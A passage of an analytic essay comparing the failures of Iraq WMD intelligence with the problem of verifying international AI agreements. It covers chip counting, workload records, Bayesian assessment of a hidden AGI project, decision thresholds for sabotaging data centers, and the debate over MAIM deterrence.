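The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report lists more than 1,500 tons of precursors and about 550 shells filled with mustard gas among the items that remained unexplained.

An error anywhere in the account could make a stock appear to be missing. Iraq had declared that its air force used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. Blix estimated that the other 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent. Nobody had seen those bombs, and the figure was only the difference between two tallies of wartime use.

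Physical evidence could verify only part of Iraq's account. Iraq said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, built to carry biological agents, at one site in 1991. UNSCOM had dug up 24, and excavations in early 2003 accounted for another 104, leaving 29 missing. The liquid in two of the bombs tested positive for anthrax. These finds made Iraq's account of the site more believable, but could not show how many such bombs Iraq had made or how much agent it had produced.

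In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said Iraq was legally required to present the missing items or convincing evidence that they no longer existed. Until it did, other countries could not be confident that the old programs were over. But he rejected the conclusion that "something exists just because it is unaccounted for".

Missing records do little to show whether a government hid its weapons or secretly destroyed them. Suppose records of destruction would be missing for 90 percent of governments that hid their weapons and 80 percent of those that secretly destroyed them. An assessor who first thought the two cases equally likely would raise the probability of hidden weapons only from 50 to 53 percent on learning that the records were missing.

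The gap in Iraq's records was still somewhat suspicious. Blix pointed out in March that Iraq could name many of the people who took part in the destruction, so it should also have kept some record of the quantities. Interviews might have helped, but UNMOVIC conducted only 14 of the 54 private interviews it requested. Even those were of uncertain value because the regime could punish the witnesses.

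Blix told the Council in June that UNSCOM had destroyed most of the weapons it dealt with before 1994, and that Iraq had declared nearly all of them. For many years afterward, neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC made a significant weapons find. Iraq might have destroyed the rest or hidden them well, but either way inspectors had proved much better at checking declared items than at discovering undeclared ones.

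### The captured trailers

Inspectors can also misread equipment that is right in front of them. After the invasion in 2003, American forces obtained two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. That May, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency announced that these were mobile plants for making biological agents. The trailers resembled the ones described by Curveball, the informant who invented much of his story. Iraqis said the trailers produced hydrogen for weather balloons, but the two agencies considered this a cover story.

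Technical experts who examined the trailers concluded that they were not suited to making biological weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later agreed, judging that the makers had almost certainly designed the equipment only to generate hydrogen and that using it to produce a biological agent would have been impractical.

The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had the trailers, so a lack of access does not explain why they mistook them for biological weapons plants. A tank on a trailer can hold a bacterial culture, but such a plant also needs ways to sterilize the equipment, feed the culture and remove the product without contaminating it. The agencies supposed that companion vehicles carried what the trailers lacked. No one had captured any such vehicles, but by assuming they existed, the agencies could keep their theory despite the missing equipment, which was the best evidence against it.

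UNMOVIC was more careful. It had asked Iraq about mobile systems before the war, and Blix said in June that neither the information nor the pictures Iraq supplied matched the trailers the Americans had described. He went no further than saying that UNMOVIC could not properly evaluate the vehicles from published material, though an analyst could have treated the mismatch as proof of concealment.

### Counting and following AI chips

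An inspector looking at a rack of AI chips would learn even less about its use than the experts learned from the trailers, because the chips look the same whatever model they are running. The simplest task would be to count them. Scher and Thiergart think that, if the host allowed it, countries could immediately begin sending inspectors to data centers to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. UNMOVIC had some 35,000 tamper-proof tags and seals to track equipment in a similar way.

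Inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1,000 of 100,000 declared chips were dummies, a random sample of 300 would include at least one dummy about 95 percent of the time. Inspectors would need to test that the sampled chips work, because the smugglers in the OBON case allegedly fooled visitors with real labels on fake servers. Sampling inside a declared building would not detect extra chips somewhere else.

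A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who has held an item and where. For AI chips, it would ideally begin at the factory, continue through every sale and end when the owner scraps the chip in front of a witness. Manufacturers and sellers already keep some of these records, but no one has combined them into an international system that could withstand false invoices and shell companies.

Such a system would start with a problem like Iraq's. Owners bought millions of chips before anyone was required to track them, and some of those chips will be missing for innocent reasons. An agreement should therefore state in advance what evidence of loss or disposal its members will accept. Otherwise, the members could argue over the missing chips for as long as the Security Council argued over Iraq's mustard shells.

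Chips might eventually report their own location. In one proposal that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the servers would time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. If the owner extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

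### The building and its network

Inspectors could also compare a data center's plans with its rooms, power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 100,000 declared H100s should need roughly 130 megawatts. If it had cooling for 250 megawatts, inspectors would ask why and look for halls missing from the plans. The owner might have a legitimate reason, such as plans to add chips next year. This check needs no new technology, and it would mainly guard against undeclared equipment at a declared site.

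Network connections are better evidence of how a site is used. Training one large model requires fast connections across the whole site, so Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The owner could still run finished text models but would find it hard to train a large one.

They expect this to require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to read the owner's code. But an owner could not accept the limit at a site used for lawful training. Better methods of training over slow connections would also weaken the limit.

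A network tap would instead copy the data passing between chips so that a trusted device could compare it with the work the owner had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as one of six approaches to verification, but someone still has to design suitable taps or find existing ones. How to analyze the copied data is also an open research problem.

### Records of workloads

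The most direct evidence of use would be a record of what every chip had been doing. The owner would keep a register of all computing jobs, and inspectors would check a selection by rerunning parts of them. Inspectors would then add up the confirmed work to see how much computing time was unaccounted for.

By the earlier estimate, training a model like Grok 4 would take 100,000 H100s about 88 days, or 211 million chip-hours. A site with that many chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 76 percent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size there. Accounting for 90 percent would leave 88 million chip-hours unexplained, too few for the run. But three such sites would have 263 million unexplained chip-hours in total, which would be enough if the owner could combine them. Inspectors therefore have to limit the total unexplained chip-hours across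 the whole country.

Companies already log their computing jobs for their own purposes, but a suspicious foreign government does not yet have a way to confirm those logs without stealing the model. Doing so would require a data center that both sides trusted to repeat the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that researchers still need tests for code and data that an owner has designed to pass a partial check while hiding other work.

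Another proposal is to fit chips with a secure processor that could save snapshots of their memory and compare those snapshots with the declared work. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

Inspectors might also want to test what an unreleased model can do. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a protected area that neither side can look into, which could let inspectors test a model without obtaining a copy. They would have to confirm that it was the model the owner used. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined government, and they warn that the tests are still immature.

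The table compares these checks, assuming that the host has let inspectors in.

| Check | Status | What it could settle about the site | What it could settle about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count and cameras | Possible now | How many chips it has, and whether they stay there | Only the most computing it could do |
| Chain of custody | Partial commercial records; international system proposed | Whether declared chips match known sales | Nothing directly |
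| Chips that report their location | Proposed; needs more secure chips | Roughly where each chip is | Nothing directly |
| Building design | Possible now | Whether it has room, power and cooling for undeclared chips | Very little |
| Limits on network speed | Proposed; close to existing technology | Which chips can work closely together | Whether large training runs are practical |
| Network taps | Proposed; needs research | How the connected chips exchange data | Whether the work matches what the owner declared |
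| Confirmed workload records | Proposed; needs research and a trusted data center | Nothing about undeclared chips | How much computing went into each declared job |

Inspectors need to count chips as well as check workload records, because even perfect records from a declared site would not reveal a second site. They still need the records because a complete chip count would not reveal a secret training run.

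*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly by researchers at RAND, an American research organization, concludes that states could eventually build several largely independent layers of verification, though owners could probably get around the technical layers until research advances. It also considers what to do if a country refuses an inspection. An agreement could presume that the country was hiding a violation, as in nuclear arms control, or treat the refusal as a breach of procedure. The second rule seems safer for AI, because a company may refuse in order to protect its trade secrets. That rule would let other members respond without claiming to know what was inside the site.

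### International access in late 2026

As of early October 2026, no public agreement gives one major AI power the right to inspect another's data centers, though the United States and China have recently agreed to talk. After a summit between the two presidents, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November.

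A dialogue could lead to inspections, but it does not itself provide any of the access UNMOVIC had. A government might learn something through the incident channel if its rival chose to report an accident, but it could not check whether the report was complete. Blix thought strong outside pressure might explain why Iraq opened its sites so readily in 2002. Neither the United States nor China faces such pressure.

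If the two countries agreed to inspections in November, their inspectors could soon count chips, compare buildings with their plans and install cameras, but they could not yet reliably confirm what the chips had been computing. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that most of the methods they studied would need years of research, and that work on some, including data centers that both sides could trust, would have to start early.

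## Turning the signs into a probability, a report and a decision

A government that cannot inspect a rival's data centers has to rely on signs it can observe from outside. Its analysts need to combine those signs into a probability and report it in words that officials will not misread. The officials then decide whether the probability is high enough to act on.

### The odds that a flagged site is guilty

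Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. For example, a probability of 20 percent equals odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of guilty sites that show a sign, divided by the share of innocent sites that show it. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless, because it is equally common at both.

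Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 500 large data centers and one of them hides an AGI effort. An unexplained jump in power use flags 90 percent of guilty sites and 5 percent of innocent ones. The odds that any one site is guilty start at 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. The odds for a flagged site are therefore 18 to 499, a probability of about 3.5 percent.

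Counting sites gives the same answer. The indicator has a 90 percent chance of flagging the guilty site, but it also flags about 25 of the 499 innocent ones, so a flagged site is far less than 90 percent likely to be guilty. The indicator is still useful, because it cuts the list from 500 sites to about 26.

Suppose the analysts also check whether each owner has bought more chips than its known customers need. If these unexplained chips are as strong a sign as the power jump and independent of it, the odds for a site with both signs rise to 324 to 499, a probability of about 39 percent. Independent means that innocent sites with a power jump are no more likely than other innocent sites to have unexplained chips. On average, about one innocent site would show both signs.

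A thermal image would add much less, since a site that draws more power also gives off more heat. Suppose the image flags 90 percent of guilty sites but also 60 percent of the innocent sites that already had a power jump. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the probability rises from 3.5 to about 5 percent. An analyst who treated the image as independent of the power jump would report 39 percent.

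The American agencies encouraged a similar mistake in the short articles on Iraq that the President received each morning. The WMD Commission noted in *Case Study* that when reports on one topic keep arriving, they seem to confirm each other, even if they all come from the same source.

### Where the figures come from

Analysts can estimate an indicator's false-alarm rate by testing it on data centers whose use they already know. If the rate turned out to be 10 percent instead of 5, a site flagged for its power use would have only a 1.8 percent chance of being a hidden AGI project. Analysts cannot measure the 90 percent figure this way because nobody has a set of hidden AGI projects to test the indicator on, so they have to estimate it from what such a project would need.

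The starting odds are even harder to justify. The example assumed the country certainly had one hidden project. If the chance of that were only 20 percent, the probability for a site with a power jump would fall from 3.5 to 0.7 percent. For a site that also had unexplained chips, it would fall from 39 to about 11 percent. Analysts should therefore report the probability they started with as well as the one they reached.

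The agencies had good reason to start with a high probability that Iraq had weapons programs. But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, most of what analysts knew about the programs dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. The newer evidence was weak, partly because of how the agencies gathered it. They told the officers who ran human sources to look for weapons production and hidden stocks, but never asked them to find out whether Iraq had such weapons at all. A former manager of the CIA's Iraq task force said the agency tended to dismiss sources who denied the programs existed, assuming they were repeating the official Iraqi line.

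An agency that keeps reports of weapons and discards denials will fill its file with reports of weapons whether or not the weapons exist, so the likelihood ratio of that file is close to 1. If analysts had started at 70 percent and the file had a ratio of 1.2, they should have finished at about 74 percent. They could fairly have written that Iraq "probably" had the weapons, but the new reports would have added little to what they already believed.

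### How the agencies described their confidence

The committee expected analysts to tell policymakers what they knew, what they did not know and what they thought. Many people credit this advice to Colin Powell, who gave it as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, years before he presented the case against Iraq at the United Nations. Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, had argued in 1964 that readers should be able to tell certain knowledge from reasoned judgment and see how sure analysts were of each judgment.

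In December 2000 the agencies wrote "we believe" before saying that Iraq had chemical agent and filled munitions. In the 2002 Estimate they dropped those words and wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They put the claim about chemical weapons only in the key judgments, the summary at the front. The officer responsible for the chemical section told the committee that he had meant the claim to sum up the detailed findings. Analysts from several agencies later said that "we judge" would have reflected their views better.

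The summary's wording mattered because, as a State Department analyst told the committee, many people read no further. They missed the footnote that explained the 500-ton stockpile figure. Those who read on may still have presumed that dual-use items were for weapons, as another of the department's analysts warned.

The agencies also included a box that sorted their main judgments into high, moderate and low confidence. Every judgment in the box about Iraq's chemical and biological capabilities was under high confidence.

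Readers could not tell from a single label whether a claim was likely or whether the evidence for it was good. Someone can be very sure that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but give a rumor the same chance of being true only because they know nothing about it. Iraq's history made it seem likely that the country had chemical weapons, but the recent evidence was poor, and the agencies needed to report both facts.

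Most of the uncertainty that the agencies did admit suggested that Iraq's programs were larger than they had judged. They warned that they were probably missing parts of the programs. The committee objected that the agencies did not also explain that the programs might be dormant.

Haste explains some of the poor wording. An estimate typically takes three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks. They held one all-day meeting on the draft and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that managed the work said those experts would only have been "an amen chorus". Several analysts told the committee that with more time they would have worded their findings more carefully, but many thought their main conclusions would have been the same. The agencies also did not use red teams, groups assigned to argue against the prevailing view.

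### The public version

The agencies published an unclassified White Paper in October 2002. The committee compared it with the classified estimate and found that the White Paper left out several important qualifications.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| New production of chemical agents | "We assess" that Iraq had begun | Iraq had begun |
| Chemical stockpile | Little specific information; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably a few hundred tons |
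| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges; Department of Energy: probably not | Most specialists: for centrifuges; some: for conventional weapons |
| Drone | Probably for biological agents; Air Force disagreed | Most analysts: probably for biological agents |
| Biological attack on the United States | If the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Possible; no conditions given |

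Writers can avoid "we" and still express doubt. A February 1998 White Paper on Iraq used the word only once but included phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 paper often presented judgments as facts by deleting the words that marked them as judgments.

Officials said they had left out the names of the disagreeing agencies because the names might show Iraq which cover story American experts would believe. But the White Paper said that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. This disclosed the possible cover story, so leaving out the names hid only the fact that the government's own nuclear experts found it convincing.

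The phrase "most agencies" in the classified version was misleading too. The majority on the tubes included two agencies that collect communications and images but do not analyze evidence from all sources. The four agencies that did were evenly split, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and the Department of Energy and INR on the other. Readers needed to know which agencies had studied the tubes, because a vote by agencies with little expertise is weak evidence of what the tubes were for.

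A careful report on the data center with the power jump might read: "We know that this site's power use rose by 130 megawatts. We do not know what is running there. We think there is about a 4 percent chance that it hides an AGI effort, assuming that the country has one such project among 500 large sites." An official who disagreed with the assumption could work out a different probability. If the report described the site only as "consistent with" a hidden project, the official could not tell whether the chance was 4 percent or 90 percent.

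### The dispute over political pressure

The Commission found no evidence for some critics' suspicion that the Bush administration had pushed analysts toward the conclusions it wanted. It reported in *Case Study* that all the analysts denied changing any judgment because of political pressure, and it blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis instead. The Senate committee also found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations.

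Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, the committee's Democratic vice chairman, called its report "absolutely first-rate," but in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Senate Intelligence Committee Report on Pre-War Intelligence on Iraq* (2004), he said that members disagreed about whether the administration had pressured the agencies to reach predetermined conclusions. He also complained that the committee had postponed what he considered the central issue, how officials had used the intelligence. He thought officials had repeatedly made Iraq's weapons programs sound more threatening than the agencies' analysis justified.

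The analysts' denials are evidence, but people don't always notice pressure or admit that they gave in to it. The Commission read the daily articles written for the President on Iraq's weapons, which the White House refused to show the Senate committee, but neither group could directly observe why an analyst had chosen one word over another. The short deadline isn't good evidence of White House pressure, because senators had requested the estimate in time for their debate on military action.

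Rockefeller's complaint about public statements has stronger support. Arms Control Today's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reports that the committee later found that the intelligence available at the time did not support several of the administration's claims about Iraq's weapons. Prados concludes in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that newly released documents tend to support charges that the administration politicized the intelligence. Officials can exaggerate a report without pressuring the people who wrote it, so these findings do not refute what the analysts said about their own work.

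### A threshold for acting

A government needs more than an accurate probability to decide what to do. Suppose it is considering whether to sabotage a data center. Let *p* be the probability that the site hides the project. Let *C* be the loss from sabotaging the site if it does not hide the project, and *L* the loss avoided by sabotaging it if it does, minus the cost of the operation.

If the government acts, its expected cost from a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when

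*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If missing a real project is as bad as attacking an innocent site, the government should act only when the probability that a site hides a project is above 50 percent. If missing a real project is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The table applies this rule to the 500 data centers.

| Evidence about the site | Probability that it is guilty | How many times larger than *C* the loss *L* must be |
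|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 499 |
| Power jump | 3.5% | 28 |
| Power jump and heat | 5.1% | 18 |
| Power jump and unexplained chips | 39% | 1.5 |

Each possible action has its own probability threshold. Asking the owner to explain a jump in power use does little harm if the site is legitimate, so a 3.5 percent chance that it isn't may be enough. The same evidence would rarely justify a missile strike, which could kill people and start a war.

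The rule also shows why dropping "we believe" was so serious. If officials treat a claim as certain, they set *p* to 100 percent, and any action that avoids some loss passes the test, however large *C* is. Policymakers who read that Iraq "has" chemical weapons had no reason to ask how bad it would be to invade a country that did not have them.

### When the possible loss is very large

Someone who fears that a rival's AGI could end their country's independence may set *L* extremely high. If *L* is 1,000 times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1 percent. In the example, a data center with no evidence against it has a 0.2 percent chance of being guilty, so by this reasoning the government should attack all 500 sites, although 499 are innocent.

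That conclusion follows from the formula only if 499 wrongful attacks would do just 499 times as much harm as one. The attacks would probably start a war long before the last one. The formula also assumes that sabotage works and leaves out what the rival does next.

If sabotage would only delay the project, the government would avoid only part of *L*. Suppose *L* is 99 times *C*, which gives a threshold of 1 percent. If the delay avoids only a tenth of *L*, the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

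Retaliation raises it further, because the rival may strike back whether or not the site was guilty. If the expected cost of retaliation is *R*, it makes a mistaken attack more expensive and a correct one less valuable:

*p* > (*C* + *R*) ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is still 99 times *C* and sabotage is fully effective, an *R* of 20 times *C* would raise the threshold from 1 to 21 percent. If retaliation would do more harm than the hidden project, the government should not attack even when it is certain the project exists.

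This gives a useful check on arguments that rest on an enormous *L*, because a government that counts the worst possible result of doing nothing also has to count the worst possible result of attacking. If an attack carries a 10 percent chance of a war as destructive as the hidden project would be, *R* is at least a tenth of *L*, and the threshold cannot fall below 10 percent no matter how large *L* becomes.

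Nobody can estimate *L* well. Suppose a hidden AGI effort would usually cause a loss of 10 times *C*, but has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 10,000 times *C*. The average loss is about 110 times *C*, and the threshold, ignoring retaliation, is 0.9 percent. If the chance of the extreme loss were 0.1 percent instead, the threshold would be 4.8 percent. A site with a 3.5 percent chance of hiding such an effort would qualify for attack under the first assumption but not the second, and no evidence about the site could show which assumption was right.

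Waiting for better evidence is often the best choice. Attacking all 26 or so sites with a power jump would give the government a 90 percent chance of hitting the hidden project, but it would also hit about 25 innocent sites. Attacking only those that also had unexplained chips would give it an 81 percent chance and hit about one innocent site. The larger attack is better only if *L* is more than about 260 times *C*. If there were a 5 percent chance that the rival would finish the project while analysts were checking chip purchases, that threshold would fall to about 180. A short delay can be worthwhile even when the possible loss is large, unless the project is very close to completion.

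### The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

The most prominent proposal for threatening such attacks is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than AGI.

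They argue that a state's superintelligence project would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or failed. A state with sole control of superintelligence might develop weapons that nobody else could resist, such as a system that could locate every nuclear submarine. A state that lost control of its system could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project before it was finished, by methods ranging from covert interference with training to strikes on data centers. If each state expected this, none would try to get far ahead.

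Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. To show that fear of a rival can lead to extreme plans, they note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither idea led to an attack, so these cases also show that a government can fear a rival's new weapon without attacking.

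The argument gives *L* a very high value in the threshold. Some of the measures its proponents recommend would make mistakes less harmful. For example, they want states to build data centers far from cities, agree on a ladder of increasingly severe responses, and let rivals see more of what happens at their sites.

### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold, responding in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), thinks states will focus on chips, computing power and data centers, which are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025 and had needed far less infrastructure than leading American models.

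Arnold writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips, assume that it was surging ahead and order sabotage, when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. The United States might also overlook an important new design and do nothing. Progress may come too suddenly for spies to follow, and may be spread across many laboratories. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because an agent sent to monitor a rival's project could also steal its methods.

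Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that the result could be a race to strike first. If each government believes the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack before the other does. One government may consider its threshold for attacking prudent, but that threshold gives the other a reason to lower its own.

An essay from the Modern War Institute compares detecting superintelligence with detecting nuclear weapons. British and American weather aircraft detected the Soviet Union's secret first nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior American officials still doubted the result. Superintelligence would probably leave no such trace. People might recognize it only gradually, and states might disagree for some time about whether anyone had it.

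### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of smarter-than-human AI, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. It concluded that the proposal's greatest weakness is the lack of a clear red line that outsiders can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their own successors. MIRI considers this too late, because a country that had reached that point might be very close to a decisive advantage. A country could also automate its research gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

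The outside signs would be especially weak evidence here, because a fleet of AI systems doing research would spend much of its time running finished models, as a chatbot service does. Measurements that distinguish training from inference would not show whether those models were designing new AI or answering customers.

Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to respond to them. It also doubts that sabotage could stop a determined rival. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier saved version, and the Stuxnet computer worm, designed to destroy centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that the essay describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's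 projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. These games were a small sample of invented scenarios, so they are weak evidence about a real conflict.

If sabotage only causes delay, a state might have to threaten much broader attacks to deter a rival that expects to gain world dominance. Such threats carry a greater risk of war. MIRI acknowledges that a good chance of losing a huge investment might still deter leaders who dislike risk, but fear of falling behind could also make them reckless.

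### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had named the strategy. They argue that their proposal would make the situation less chaotic because governments would discuss their limits, start with milder responses and gradually accept verification.

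Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the demand for exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Even a rival that refused to stop would progress more slowly, because it would have to spend money protecting its project.

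The comparison with the power grid is loose. Everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, even if they were unsure who had caused it, but a government might not be able to tell whether a rival had automated its AI research. A vague limit can work when both sides can see roughly how close they are to it, but it is much less useful when one side does not know what the other is doing.

The defenders also make two claims about early sabotage that are in tension. They say deterrence does not require a victim to know who attacked it, but they expect mild attacks to signal to the victim that it has crossed a line. Large training runs often stop because of ordinary faults, and a developer that mistook sabotage for such a fault would learn nothing about its rival's limits. A developer that recognized the sabotage but not the reason for it might retaliate.

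MAIM's defenders are right that criticizing it does not remove the temptation to attack. MAIM would help if it led governments to exchange information and try safer responses before dangerous ones. It would do harm if it persuaded them that weak evidence was enough to justify a strike, or if each expected the other to strike first. Neither side has shown which effect would be larger.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, without having to guess what a data center was for. But the line would also apply to ordinary companies, and states would have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI to enforce it.
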